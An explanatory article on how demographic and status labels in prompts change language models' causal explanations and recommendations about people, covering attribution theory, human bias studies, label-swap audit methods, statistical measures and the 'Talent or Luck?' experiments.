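# How demographic and status labels in prompts change language models' reasons and recommendations about people

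## What a label, an attribution and a recommendation are

Large language models are programs that produce text in response to a written request, called a prompt. People sometimes ask them for judgments about other people, such as why a pupil failed an exam, which applicant to interview, or who on a team should take a course. These prompts often contain a label, which is a word or phrase that states a person's group or status, such as "58 years old", "immigrant", "low-income" or "senior". Researchers ask whether labels change the model's output when everything else about the person stays the same.

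Suppose a manager has one place on a training course and two employees who both missed their sales targets. The manager briefly describes each one to a model, mentions in passing that one is "senior", and asks who should get the place and why. The reply will contain a recommendation, which is the name of the person who should go. It will probably also contain an attribution, which is the cause the model gives for what happened to a person. For example, the attribution might be that the senior employee had a difficult territory, while the other prepared badly for client meetings. The label "senior" can change the recommendation, the attribution or both.

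A label can change the explanation without changing the recommendation, or the reverse, because a recommendation depends on more than the cause of past results. The label might turn "prepared badly" into "had bad luck" but leave the choice as it was, because the other employee's record was weaker. Or the explanation might stay the same while the choice changes, because a senior person seems to need a course less or to deserve it more. Detecting both kinds of change requires checking both the explanations and the recommendations.

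"Senior" is a status label because it states rank, as do "undergraduate" and "principal investigator". Rank often indicates experience, so a different answer for a senior employee is not necessarily unfair. But if the manager has already given both employees' years of service and results, the word adds little that should affect the answer.

### Causes inside and outside the person

The terms for sorting explanations come from attribution theory, the branch of social psychology that studies how people explain events. The psychologist Fritz Heider laid its foundation in 1958. He wrote that, in everyday thinking, the result of an action depends on "factors within the person and factors within the environment" (quoted in Weiner, 1985, *An Attributional Theory of Achievement Motivation and Emotion*). Psychologists now call these internal and external causes. Heider also divided the personal factors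 into ability (whether someone *can* reach a goal) and effort (whether they *try*) (Weiner and Kukla, 1970, *An attributional analysis of achievement motivation*).

In 1971, Bernard Weiner and colleagues turned this into a scheme for explaining success and failure. They named four main causes and sorted them by locus (whether the cause lies inside or outside the person) and stability (whether it tends to stay the same over time). Ability is internal and stable, effort is internal and unstable, task difficulty is external and stable, and luck is external and unstable. A third property, controllability, came later because effort and mood are both internal and unstable, but a person can decide to try harder and usually cannot decide to be in a better mood. In *A Theory of Motivation for Some Classroom Experiences*, Weiner (1979) combined the three properties to get eight kinds of cause.

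| | Internal, stable | Internal, unstable | External, stable | External, unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncontrollable | Ability | Mood | Task difficulty | Luck |
| Controllable | Typical effort | Immediate effort | Teacher bias | Unusual help from others |

Some causes do not fit neatly into one cell. A teacher's bias is controllable by the teacher but hardly by the pupil, a problem that Weiner left open. By 1985 Weiner had also criticised the original four-cause version: ability is not stable if a person can learn, effort can look like a fixed trait once someone has a reputation as lazy, and some people think of luck as something a person has. Weiner warned that researchers who let people choose only among the four standard causes may draw false conclusions, because people also explain results by illness, other people's help or a supervisor's prejudice.

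That warning now applies to language models. *Talent or Luck?* (Raj, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) applies attribution theory to them with a large set of prompts in which a person succeeds or fails and the model selects effort, ability, task difficulty or luck as the cause. With only these options, the test can't detect whether a model would have attributed a failure to a biased examiner.

In this line of work, attribution bias means a systematic difference in the causes a model gives for the same outcome when only the label changes. Research on systems that cite documents uses the phrase in an unrelated sense. There, "attribution" means crediting a statement to its author or source, and the bias is crediting some authors or sources wrongly or more readily than others.

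Psychologists have also described a bias that does not depend on group labels. Under the actor–observer asymmetry, which Raj and colleagues take from Jones and Nisbett, people tend to explain their own behaviour by circumstances and other people's by character. For example, a student might blame her own failure on an unfair test and a classmate's on not studying. The point of view in a prompt may therefore matter as much as the label. If an employee writes "I missed my target" and a manager writes "she missed her target", the two replies could differ because the speaker changed, so a fair test of a label has to hold the speaker constant.

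### Why the cause matters for help

Stability governs what people expect to happen next. In a 1976 experiment that Weiner describes, participants succeeded up to five times in a row at a puzzle with patterned blocks and then estimated how many of the next ten they would solve. Those who put their success down to stable causes (being good at such tasks, or the tasks being easy) expected more further successes than those who credited effort or luck. Whether the cause was internal or external made no difference. Valle and Frieze, in a model that Weiner reports, wrote the relation as

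P = f{E + O[f(S)]}

where P is the prediction for the future, E the expectation held beforehand, O the latest outcome and S the degree to which stable causes explain it. An outcome that looks like a fluke barely moves the prediction. The same reasoning, Weiner argued, should hold when people judge others.

When a technician fails a certification exam, a supervisor who blames low ability may expect another failure and see a course as a waste of money, while one who blames poor preparation may see a course as the obvious remedy. Some school programmes of the 1970s applied this principle to how pupils explained their own failures. They tried to get children who blamed low ability to blame a lack of effort instead, so that they would keep trying.

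But willingness to help also depends on whether the person could have avoided the problem, not only on the chance that help will work. Simon and Weiner asked participants to rate, on a ten-point scale, how likely they were to lend lecture notes to a classmate, and varied the reason the classmate had none. Weiner reports an average of 6.74 when the cause lay in the classmate but was beyond their control, such as being unable to take good notes. When the cause lay with the professor or an employer, the average was 7.35 or 6.98, depending on whether that person could have avoided the problem. It fell to 3.13 when the classmate could have avoided the problem. These are stated intentions about an imaginary classmate, but the gap is very large. "Did not prepare" implies both that the person could do better next time and that they are to blame, so a supervisor could reasonably respond with a training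 course or a reprimand. The attribution alone does not determine the recommendation, even when no label is involved.

### What people do with identical results

Experiments on human judges offer a comparison for language models. In 1974, Kay Deaux and Tim Emswiller asked people to explain an equally good performance by a man or a woman. Deaux (1983) recalls in *This Week's Citation Classic* that when the task had masculine associations, people credited the man relatively more with skill and the woman more with luck. On a feminine task, their explanations for the man and the woman did not differ.

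Later research made the result look more fragile. According to *He's skilled, she's lucky* (1996), a meta-analysis that statistically pooled such studies, the strength of the findings for every cause except effort depends on researchers not having measured the causes independently. For example, when participants divide a fixed number of points among several causes, every point taken from ability must go to another cause, so luck may rise merely because ability fell. The same problem arises when a language model must spread its probabilities over four answer options.

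Bias also depends on how much the judge knows about the person's own contribution. In *No Credit Where Credit Is Due* (Heilman and Haynes, 2005), 60 students read the file of a man and a woman who had together built an excellent investment portfolio, and each student rated one of the two. All the students saw the same performance scores, but the heading on the form varied. When the heading presented the scores as the individual's own, students rated the man's competence at 8.13 out of 9 and the woman's at 8.22. When it presented them as the pair's joint scores, the man received 7.29 and the woman 5.64. The bias appeared when the record didn't make clear who had done the work, and prompts that describe people in a few lines also leave out a lot of information.

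*It's Complicated* (Farrell and Frank, 2022), a study of business professionals, provides the clearest case of explanations and recommendations diverging. The participants, mostly in management jobs, played a team leader at a bank, and 135 of them were in the conditions relevant here. Each read one subordinate's strong or weak results for the year, under the name Thomas Roan, Jennifer Roan or no name, with a matching silhouette. They divided 100 points among possible causes of the performance and rated, from 1 to 7, whether the subordinate had what it takes to succeed after a promotion. Firms use this type of judgment to decide who gets leadership training and mentoring.

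| | Thomas | Jennifer | No name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong results: points for ability | 48.4 | 36.4 | 49.5 |
| Strong results: rated potential | 4.41 | 5.35 | 4.57 |
| Weak results: points for lack of ability | 25.8 | 42.1 | 27.3 |
| Weak results: rated potential | 3.48 | 3.71 | 3.35 |

With strong results, Jennifer got less credit for ability than Thomas but a higher rating for potential. With weak results, participants blamed ability far more for Jennifer and unreasonable targets more for Thomas (31 points, against 11 for Jennifer), yet the ratings of potential hardly differed. Farrell and Frank think that employers' emphasis on diversity raised the ratings of women but left the stereotype about ability in place. They did not ask participants about diversity because they feared polite answers, so this remains an interpretation. The groups were also small, with 21 to 25 people each. Still,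 the promotion ratings alone would have shown no disadvantage for Jennifer, and predicting them from the explanations would have given the wrong result.

In the column without a name, participants treated the banker almost exactly as they treated Thomas, presumably because they pictured a man. A neutral description is a useful control condition, but readers may still assume the attribute it leaves out. The same caution applies when a researcher compares "a senior employee" with "an employee".

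Evidence on ethnicity and job performance suggests a closer link between explanations of performance and career opportunity. *Job Performance Attributions and Career Advancement Prospects* (Greenhaus and Parasuraman, 1993) examined how supervisors judged real managers. Supervisors were less likely to credit Black managers' performance to ability and effort than white managers', and more likely to credit it to help from others. They also saw weaker career prospects for Black managers, and performance ratings and attributions to ability accounted for the whole effect. Some of the differences in attribution shrank as supervisors gained experience of working with the manager. Because this was a field study, it could not hold the managers' actual performance constant, as an experimenter does with Thomas and Jennifer.

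A group label can also affect explanations differently depending on the outcome. According to a summary in The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, Carton and Rosette found that people were more likely to see Black American football quarterbacks than white ones as incompetent leaders after a defeat. After a win, that difference disappeared, and Black quarterbacks got more credit for athleticism. Averaging over wins and defeats would obscure both effects, which is a good reason to test models on success and failure separately.

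### Rank and expected competence

The theory relevant to status labels comes from sociology. Joseph Berger and colleagues wanted to explain why groups of apparent equals, given a joint task, quickly form a hierarchy in which some members talk more and have more influence. *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (Barkett, 2026) describes their proposal that members form expectations about how valuable each person's contributions will be, and base these partly on status characteristics such as occupation, gender or race, even when those are logically irrelevant to the task. In the classic experiment, participants made a choice, saw a partner's choice, and could then keep or change their own. Researchers measured how often participants deferred to the partner.

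In one version of Barkett's experiment, two copies of the same small OpenAI model rated the sentiment of film reviews. The copy introduced as a "junior trainee" moved towards its partner's rating in 59% of trials, while the copy introduced as "senior expert and team leader" did so in 24%. The difference vanished when the senior title went to a weaker model paired with a stronger one. So a title can shift a model's output when the two models are otherwise identical. However, deferring to a partner is a different task from judging a third person.

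For the manager's two employees, the theory predicts that "senior" raises expected competence, but it doesn't determine who should get the training place. Higher expected competence can make someone look like a good investment or like someone with nothing left to learn, so the same label could help in a prompt about promotion and hurt in one about training.

### Labels and proxy cues

Participants inferred Thomas or Jennifer Roan's gender from a name and a silhouette, not from a label in the strict sense, such as "this employee is a woman". Names and silhouettes are proxy cues, details that suggest a group without stating it. Pronouns and club memberships are also proxy cues.

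Proxy cues resemble real documents, since a CV nearly always has a name on it and seldom states the applicant's ethnicity. They also make a study's purpose less obvious. Farrell and Frank showed each participant only one subordinate because a visible comparison would have revealed the purpose and invited socially acceptable answers. But a name suggests several things at once. *Unpacking Name-Based Race Discrimination* (Abel and Burger, 2023) found widespread beliefs that people with names perceived as Black have less education, lower productivity and weaker noncognitive skills. In its hiring experiment, participants were 30 percentage points more likely to hire workers whom they perceived as white. Even for the same name, people who perceived it as Black held more negative beliefs about the person than people who did not, so perceived race matters in its own right. Still, replacing one name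 with another may change a person's apparent education as well as their apparent ethnicity.

An explicit label avoids some of this confusion but is conspicuous. Many prompts mix the two. One example from Raj and colleagues introduces the winner of a mathematics competition as "Wei, a Chinese", giving both a name and a nationality. If a model's explanation changes when both are replaced, the identity as described made a difference, but the result doesn't show whether the name or the stated nationality was responsible.

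## How the effect of a label is measured

The basic method for measuring a label's effect is the label swap, in which a researcher runs the same prompt again with only the label changed. To test the word "senior" in the manager's prompt about a training place, a researcher would:

1. write a description of an employee's record, with a gap for the label;
2. fill the gap with "a senior employee", "a junior employee" and, as a control condition, "an employee";
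3. send each version to the model in a new conversation, with the same question and the same possible answers;
4. repeat the procedure with other records and compare the answers.

The record is the same in every version, so a systematic difference in the answers must come from the label. One pair of answers can't show that a difference is systematic, because a model may give different answers to the same prompt.

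### From job applications to prompts

The label swap comes from the correspondence experiment, which social scientists have used for at least fifty years to study discrimination by people. They send employers or landlords written applications that differ only in a detail such as the applicant's name, and compare the responses. In the best-known example, from 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements with fictitious résumés. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (Webster, 2025) reports that résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than identical ones with African American-sounding names.

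Gaebler, Goel and colleagues applied the method to language models in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*. They took 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district and first asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to rate them, unaltered, from 1 to 5. The model gave women the top score more often than men, and Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white applicants. The estimates of these differences were imprecise, and the higher-scoring groups may have contained better candidates.

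The researchers therefore made eight versions of each application, one for every combination of four ethnic groups and two genders. They changed the names, pronouns and titles, removed details that might contradict the new identity, such as a mention of a husband, and randomly assigned colleges from three similar Texas universities. With differences in qualifications ruled out as an explanation, the eight models they tested still rated women moderately higher than men and mostly rated minority candidates higher than white ones.

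If a swap makes no difference, the reason may be that the model didn't detect the cue. Gaebler and colleagues checked for this by asking the models to state each invented applicant's race and gender. In most cases, more than 90% of the answers matched the intended identity.

The opposite problem is that a name may convey too much. Abel and Burger found that people infer education and productivity, as well as race, from names, and some models make similar inferences. In *AgentFairBench* (2026), four models classified a set of names by race, gender and social status. All four identified the intended race every time, and none classified a white-coded name as lower status. Qwen, a Chinese model, classified no Black-coded names as lower status either, but another model classified 93% of them that way. If that model rates a candidate lower after a swap to a Black-coded name, the reason could be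 race, social status or both.

Researchers can separate the effects of two signals by varying them independently. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) did this for gender and class by using high-status and low-status Chilean names for both women and men. Even a clear association between a name and a status may not affect a model's decisions, and *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) distinguishes between the association and its effect. If a model links a surname to an elite university, a separate test is needed to show whether it favours people with that surname.

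A name-swap test can also miss unequal treatment of groups that results from how applicants write or what they have done. Gaebler and colleagues imagine a hiring system that deletes names and pronouns before rating anyone, which would pass the test perfectly. But when they removed these details from the real applications, language models could still infer race and gender accurately from what remained.

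### Scores and choices

When the answer is a score, the simplest measure is the difference from the control condition:

Δ = mean score with the label − mean score without the label

*Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues, 2026) used this measure with 900 short descriptions of school pupils. Each description referred either to "a student" or to a pupil with one of 14 labels, such as "low-income", and six models answered questions about the pupil on four-point scales. The attribution scale ran from lack of effort (1) to external factors (4), so a positive Δ means that the label moved the explanation towards causes outside the pupil. Other scales covered recommendations, such as whether the pupil belonged in remedial or advanced classes, so Δ can show whether a label changes the explanation, the recommendation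 or both. Δ cannot be calculated for the four separate causes that Raj and colleagues offered their models, because categories such as effort and luck cannot be averaged, so researchers have to compare how often the model gives each cause.

The control condition can mislead if any label changes the score. Webster asked 13 versions of commercial chatbots to rate résumés from 1 to 100. The résumés carried names typical of Black, Hispanic or white Americans or, as the control, the words "Name Redacted". For an underqualified candidate, one version of Google's Gemini scored all three groups lower than the control. For a highly qualified candidate, one version of Anthropic's Claude scored all three groups higher. A researcher who compared only the Black-coded names with the control would have found a racial penalty in the Gemini version and a racial bonus in the Claude version, although scores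 for the white-coded names moved in the same direction. Comparing the labels with one another as well as with the control is safer.

Changes in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average. If "senior" raises the score in half the cases and lowers it by the same amount in the other half, Δ is zero. Some researchers therefore report a flip rate, the share of cases in which the verdict changes when the label does. In *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026), where models judged the work of call-centre staff, this rate reached 16.4% when the prompt included information about the worker's past performance.

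When a model chooses between two people, as it would for the manager with one training place, the usual measure is the selection rate. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) defines this rate for equally qualified candidates as the share of pairs in which the model picks the person from a given group. If the group makes no difference, the rate should be about 0.5.

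The order of the two people has to vary too, since a model may favour whoever comes first. Castleman and colleagues randomised it. A stricter approach is to run every combination of label and order. With employees A and B, that means four prompts, because either can be senior and either can come first. A model that always picks the first person, or always prefers A's record, will choose the senior employee in two of the four prompts, a selection rate of 0.5. A model that always follows the label will have a rate of 1. This design prevents an order effect from being mistaken for a label effect, but a very strong order effect can still hide the label's influence, because the label then rarely changes whom the model picks.

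### Hard and soft ratings

A score can stay the same even though the label has made another score more likely. Before a model outputs a number, it assigns a probability to each possible one. The hard rating is the single score that the model outputs. The soft rating, or expected score, is the average of all possible scores weighted by their probabilities:

expected score = Σ r × P(r)

Here r is a possible score and P(r) is its probability. Suppose a model rates an employee's potential from 1 to 10 and only three scores have any real chance of appearing. The figures below are invented.

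| | P(6) | P(7) | P(8) | Hard rating | Soft rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "an employee" | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 7 | 6.8 |
| "a senior employee" | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 7 | 7.2 |

The hard rating is 7 in both cases, but the label raised the soft rating by 0.4. Nobody will see a difference if the software always takes the most likely score, but if it draws scores at random according to their probabilities, as many applications do, the senior employee will get an 8 three times as often.

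Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025), in *Justice in Judgment*, used both measures to test how an author's university affects a model's rating of a scientific paper. For one small model, Ministral 8B, hard ratings were tied in 94.2% of comparisons on accepted papers, while soft ratings were higher for the stronger university in 68.6%. The researchers rounded soft ratings to two decimal places, so a difference of only 0.01 counted as a win. A model can favour one university very consistently but by a tiny amount, so a reader needs the average difference as well as the percentage of wins.

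Soft ratings require access to the model's probabilities, and Macharla Vasu and colleagues reported only hard ratings for the two commercial models in their study, from Google and OpenAI. The researchers calculated each soft rating after the model had written its comments on the paper. Because the model wrote those comments with the university in its prompt, the comments may already reflect part of the label's effect.

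### Repeated runs and chance findings

Most chatbots choose each word partly at random, so researchers need to know how much scores vary when the prompt stays the same. Webster submitted each redacted résumé six times, and some models gave almost the same score every time. But for the weakest résumé, one Gemini version's scores had a standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) of 29.5% of their average. With that much spread, Webster calculates, a candidate who averages 75 could plausibly score from 53 to 97 on a given run. A few runs would not be enough to reliably detect a five-point label effect in such a model.

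More runs reduce this noise, but they don't make up for a narrow choice of prompts. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) tested 216 versions of a start-up founder's profile and ran each one 25 times, for 5,400 answers per model, but it used only three names for each combination of gender and origin. Running one name 25 times gives a precise estimate for that name but doesn't show how the model would treat other names from the same group.

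Adamczyk and colleagues instead wrote ten descriptions for each situation and took one answer per prompt. To justify this, they ran part of the experiment five times and found that the results correlated at 0.89 from run to run (1 would be perfect agreement). They checked this on only one of the six models, and only for prompts with no information beyond the label.

A label swap produces pairs of prompts that differ only in the label, and good analyses compare the results within each pair. A strong candidate will score well under any label, so the difference within each pair is more informative than a comparison of two large pools of scores. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a method developed mainly by staff of the recruitment company ManpowerGroup, uses tests designed for such pairs. One of them, McNemar's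 test, uses only the pairs in which a yes-or-no decision changed, and checks whether more changed in one direction than in the other.

Large experiments also risk false positives because they involve so many comparisons. By convention, a difference is statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. Adamczyk and colleagues made 756 comparisons between a label and the control. If no label had any effect, about 38 would still pass this test.

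The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. Webster had 18 main comparisons, so the threshold fell from 0.05 to about 0.0028. With 756 comparisons it would fall below 0.0001, and many real effects would fail. Adamczyk and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead, which accepts some false findings but limits their share. It ranks the results by p-value (the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large), starting with the smallest. It then looks for the last result that satisfies

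p ≤ (rank ÷ number of comparisons) × 0.05

and counts that result and all those ranked before it as significant. In this study 111 comparisons passed, or 14.7%. The limit for the 111th was about 0.0073. The procedure aims to keep false findings to around 5% of those that pass, which here would be five or six. The other 645 comparisons don't prove that the labels had no effect, since some effects may have been too small to detect.

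Correcting for multiple comparisons can change a study's conclusion. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes an experiment by Vohra and Ravikiran on hiring, lending and medical triage, with applications that differed only by name. None of their 36 preregistered comparisons remained significant after correction. They also found that switching between asking for a rating and asking for a ranking changed the results about as much as the demographic differences did.

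### Wording and placement

A label effect found with one prompt may not appear with another. Gaebler and colleagues tested this by having a model translate their instructions into a foreign language and back. This produced four new versions with different vocabulary, such as "educator" for "teacher". The effects of race and gender changed only slightly with GPT-3.5, the only model they tested this way.

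The position of a label in the prompt may matter as well. Many applications give a model both a system prompt, which contains standing instructions from the company that runs the application and is usually hidden from the user, and a user prompt, which is the user's own message. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) tested six commercial models with 50 demographic descriptions placed in either the system prompt or the user prompt. In one experiment, the models ranked four cases by priority, such as patients waiting for an organ transplant, in each of 40 scenarios. The labels described the user who asked for the ranking, not the cases, so they should not have affected the ranking.

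The researchers compared rankings using Kendall's τ. When there are no ties, τ is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the number in the opposite order, all divided by the total number of pairs. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1. Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked the transplant patients A, B, C, D when the user prompt described the user as Black, and A, C, B, D when the same description was in the system prompt. Four patients make six pairs, and only B and C changed order, so τ is (5 − 1) ÷ 6, or 0.67. In five of the six models, explicit labels moved the rankings further from the ranking without a label when they were in the system prompt than when they were in the user prompt.

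However, the two prompts also differed in wording. The user prompt stated the identity as "I am" followed by the description. The system prompt told the model whom it was talking to and added that it should answer in a way that "stays true to the nature of this identity". This instruction encourages the model to act on the label, and may explain why Gemini imitated African American speech in its reply to the system prompt in the transplant example. The experiment shows that the two complete prompts had different effects, but not how much of the difference was due to position. It is safest to test a label in the position and wording that the real application uses. If a company's software inserts "58 years old" from a staff record into the system prompt, a test with the age in the manager's message may give the wrong result.

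### Tasks with a known right answer

Swapping a label can show whether a model's answer changes, but usually not which answer is better. Finding that out requires tasks with a known right answer. Castleman and colleagues build such tasks from real job advertisements. They start with a résumé that meets exactly the required qualifications, then remove one to three of them or add one to three others that the employer would like. The model should always choose the résumé with more qualifications. They also create pairs of equally qualified candidates, where the model should decline to choose if it has that option.

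The test needs both pairs of equal candidates and pairs in which one candidate is better. For software engineering jobs, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B declined to choose between equal candidates 96% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so 95% of the time. But when one candidate was better, Llama picked that person only 72% of the time, against 97% for Claude. Nearly all of Llama's errors were further refusals to choose, so part of its apparent fairness came from a general tendency not to choose.

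Webster calls this type of result the "Illusion of Neutrality": a model looks unbiased because it can't tell suitable candidates from unsuitable ones. In Webster's audit, the fast version of xAI's Grok showed little bias. Webster then asked the models to rate candidates for jobs outside their field. For a human resources post, ChatGPT's fast version gave 83 to an experienced HR manager, 61 to a manager from a bank's call centre and 24 to a finance manager. Grok gave them 92, 92 and 89. Its ratings of a service worker's résumé for a post as finance director also depended almost entirely on whether the résumé was full of misused financial terms. Grok had rated strong, medium and weak résumés differently for the jobs they were written for, but its failure to account for relevant experience makes its low bias weak evidence of fairness.

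Simple arithmetic can also determine the right answer. In an invented example, a model has to allocate calls to one of two call-centre agents, each with a fixed speed and accuracy. The efficiency score is time divided by accuracy, which is roughly the number of seconds spent per correct result, so lower is better. An agent who takes 45 seconds and is right 94% of the time scores about 47.9 (45 ÷ 0.94). The other takes 40 seconds but is right only 80% of the time and scores 50, so the right choice is the slower agent.

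Suppose the model picks the more efficient of two agents almost every time when both are anonymous, but only 60% of the time when the more efficient one is labeled "junior". Choosing at random would give 50%.

The near-perfect results with anonymous agents would rule out the illusion that Webster describes, because the model could clearly do the task. Knowing which agent is more efficient would also show whether the label makes the model's choices worse. If the two agents were equally good, a preference for one label might not reduce efficiency, but here the label leads the model to choose the less efficient agent in two cases out of five.

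Even then, the label may carry real information. A distressed caller may need someone with experience, which speed and accuracy don't capture, so some allocations counted as errors could be defensible for emotional calls. A stricter test would also state how well each agent had handled upset callers, so that the label would add less information.

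## Experiments that ask a model why someone succeeded or failed

*Talent or Luck?*, published by Raj and colleagues in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2026, is the most direct test of whether labels change a model's explanations. In about 140,000 prompts, the researchers told models that a person had succeeded or failed, varied the person's gender, race, religion or nationality, and asked for the cause. The main experiments used three models that anyone can download: Aya-Expanse-8B, Qwen-32B and Llama-3.3-70B. They have 8, 32 and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), respectively.

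### The prompts and their four answers

OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote 400 templates for the test. They cover 20 successes and 20 failures in each of ten settings: education, sports, healthcare, the workplace, art and leisure, technology, media, economics, law and policy, and the environment. Each template has one gap for a name and one for a group. The researchers used five male and five female names for each of 15 nationalities, six racial groups and six religions.

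One filled-in template begins "Mei, a Chinese, won a national math competition." The model then chooses among four causes for the win. A matching prompt describes someone who failed to qualify.

| Cause | After winning | After failing to qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | She practiced problem-solving for months to prepare. | She didn't spend enough time practicing problem-solving. |
| Ability | She had a natural gift for mathematics. | She struggled with mathematical concepts. |
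| Task difficulty | The questions were straightforward for someone at her level. | The questions were unusually difficult. |
| Luck | She got lucky with questions she had recently studied. | None of the topics she had prepared came up. |

Some of the failure templates suggest the cause of the failure. Bad luck alone probably doesn't explain why a person "missed her scholarship application deadline", or why her employer passed her over for promotion "due to underperformance". This wording may hide a real difference between groups, though it can't create a false one, because every group gets the same templates.

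### The internal–external score

Raj and colleagues did not simply count the answers. Like the soft ratings described earlier, their score uses the probability that the model assigns to each option:

d = (p_effort + p_ability) − (p_difficulty + p_luck)

A positive d means the model attributes the outcome more to causes inside the person than to the situation, and a negative d means the reverse. In the invented example below, the two prompts differ only in the label.

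| | Effort | Ability | Task difficulty | Luck | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label A | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Label B | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

A higher score for the person with label A means the model attributes more of the outcome to that person. This favors A if both people succeeded and counts against A if both failed, so the researchers keep successes and failures separate. Because the four probabilities add up to 1, a gap of 0.30 in d means that 15 percentage points of probability have shifted between internal and external causes.

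The score pools effort and ability, a limitation Raj and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a model assigns 0.60 to low effort and 0.10 to low ability when explaining one employee's failure, and the reverse for another's. If external causes get 0.30 in both cases, both employees have a d of 0.40. But a manager might tell the first to prepare better and give up on the second. d would also miss a stereotype of a group as hard-working but not gifted.

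The researchers tested whether each group's d differed from zero in each setting, and between 78% and 89% of these tests were significant after correction for multiple comparisons, depending on the model and the type of label. However, a model that credits everyone's success to effort would give significant results in every test on success, even if it treated all groups the same. Zero is therefore not a neutral point, and evidence of bias has to come from differences between groups.

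### One person alone

In the simplest design, where the prompt describes one person, the models' explanations differed a great deal. Aya mostly explained both success and failure by task difficulty and luck, and used ability least. Qwen and Llama relied most on effort and least on task difficulty, although Qwen also often explained failure by luck. So two companies using different models could get different explanations for the same employee, apart from any effect of demographic or status labels.

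Raj and colleagues compared three Llama models to examine the role of size. The versions with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters tended to give external causes, and the 70-billion version tended to give internal ones. The three models come from different releases (3.2, 3.1 and 3.3), so size may not be the only reason for the difference.

The models' explanations also varied by setting. They tended to choose effort as the reason for success in healthcare, education, sports and the workplace. For failures in education, technology and the environment, Aya mainly chose task difficulty, while Qwen and Llama chose both effort and task difficulty.

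The clearest differences were between men and women. The models gave internal causes more often for Asian, Middle Eastern and Hispanic women than for men from the same groups, and they gave mostly external causes for White and Black men. They often attributed failure to internal causes when the person was Russian, French, German, Japanese or Korean.

The paper gives few exact sizes for these differences, but the chart scales in its first version, from May 2025, show how large they could be. For Aya's explanations of success in education, Raj and colleagues plotted all 15 nationalities on a scale of ±0.06. If the scores follow the formula exactly, the model gave internal causes between 47% and 53% of the probability, so no two nationalities differed by more than 6 percentage points. For failure in education, the scale was ±0.23, which allows a difference of up to 23 points. Qwen's charts for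 art and leisure show the opposite pattern, with a wider scale for success (±0.15) than for failure (±0.06). These conversions are tentative because the published appendix says the researchers used log probabilities, which could put the scores on a different scale.

When Raj and colleagues changed the wording of nationality labels, such as from "a Chinese" to "who is Chinese", Llama chose the same cause in 80% to 99% of cases, depending on the nationality and setting. They consider this stable, but in sports the answer changed in 20% of cases for African people and 6% for Americans. Some of these changes may be random.

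### Two people together

The next design puts two people of the same gender in one prompt, and both succeed or both fail. The model explains each outcome separately. The researchers then compare a person's score in this prompt with the same person's score alone:

Δd = d alone − d paired

The sign of Δd is easy to misread because the score beside another person is subtracted from the score alone. If someone scores 0.40 alone and 0.50 beside another person, Δd is −0.10, which means the explanation became *more* internal. A more internal explanation gives the person more credit for a success but more blame for a failure.

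When a second person appeared in the prompt, Aya and Llama gave more internal explanations for both success and failure. Qwen also gave more internal explanations for failure, but more external ones for success. Raj and colleagues summarise the results as less credit for success and more blame for failure when two people appear together. Only Qwen fully fits that summary, because Aya and Llama gave more credit for success.

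The shift may also reflect both the presence of another person and that person's label. Separating these influences requires comparing the shifts for different partners. Aya and Llama gave more internal explanations for Black, White and Hispanic people whoever the partner was, which suggests that the presence of a second person mattered more than the partner's race. Qwen's treatment of East Asian people looks more like an effect of the label on the person being judged, since the model was especially likely to attribute their success to external causes when they appeared with someone else.

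The appendix also reports a simpler measure, the score of one person minus the score of the other in the same prompt. A positive number after success favors the first person, the reverse of Δd. When both people had the same gender and the same outcome, this difference was close to zero. It was larger between men and women. For example, the models attributed the success of Middle Eastern and East Asian men to luck or an easy task more often than they did the success of Hispanic women.

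### A person and an observer

In the last design, the prompt includes an observer's explanation of the outcome. For example, it might state that Mei won the competition and that Emma, an American, said Mei got lucky with the questions. The model then gives its own explanation. To isolate the effect of the observer's identity, Raj and colleagues also ran prompts that included an observer's explanation without stating the observer's identity.

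In the first version of the paper, Raj and colleagues found that the observer's opinion alone swayed the models considerably, especially when the person had failed. A manager who writes "I think she was just lucky" may therefore influence the model's explanation, whatever labels the prompt contains.

The results on the observer's identity are harder to interpret. In one analysis, adding the identity changed little for Aya and more for Qwen and Llama, and Raj and colleagues conclude that larger models are more sensitive to it. In another analysis, which divides the change by how much the scores vary, the observer's identity influenced Aya most and Llama least when the person had succeeded. Both results can be true because the measures differ, but together they don't support a simple rule about model size.

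### Do marginalised groups get less credit and more blame?

Raj and colleagues summarise their findings on individuals as showing that marginalised groups get less credit for success and more blame for failure, but their detailed results are more mixed.

| Prompt | Result | Fits the summary? |
|---|---|---|
| Two people, art and leisure | Black people fared worse than any other group | Yes |
| Two people, law and policy | Middle Eastern, East Asian and Black people consistently fared worse | Yes |
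| Two people, workplace | Buddhists and Sikhs consistently fared worse than other religious groups | Yes |
| Two people, success | Qwen and Llama favoured Sikhs and Buddhists | No |
| One person | Asian, Middle Eastern and Hispanic women got more internal attributions than men from the same groups | Only for failure |
| One person, failure | Models often blamed French and German people, as well as Russian, Japanese and Korean people | Mostly no |
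| Two people, failure | Models blamed White people more and East Asian people less | No |

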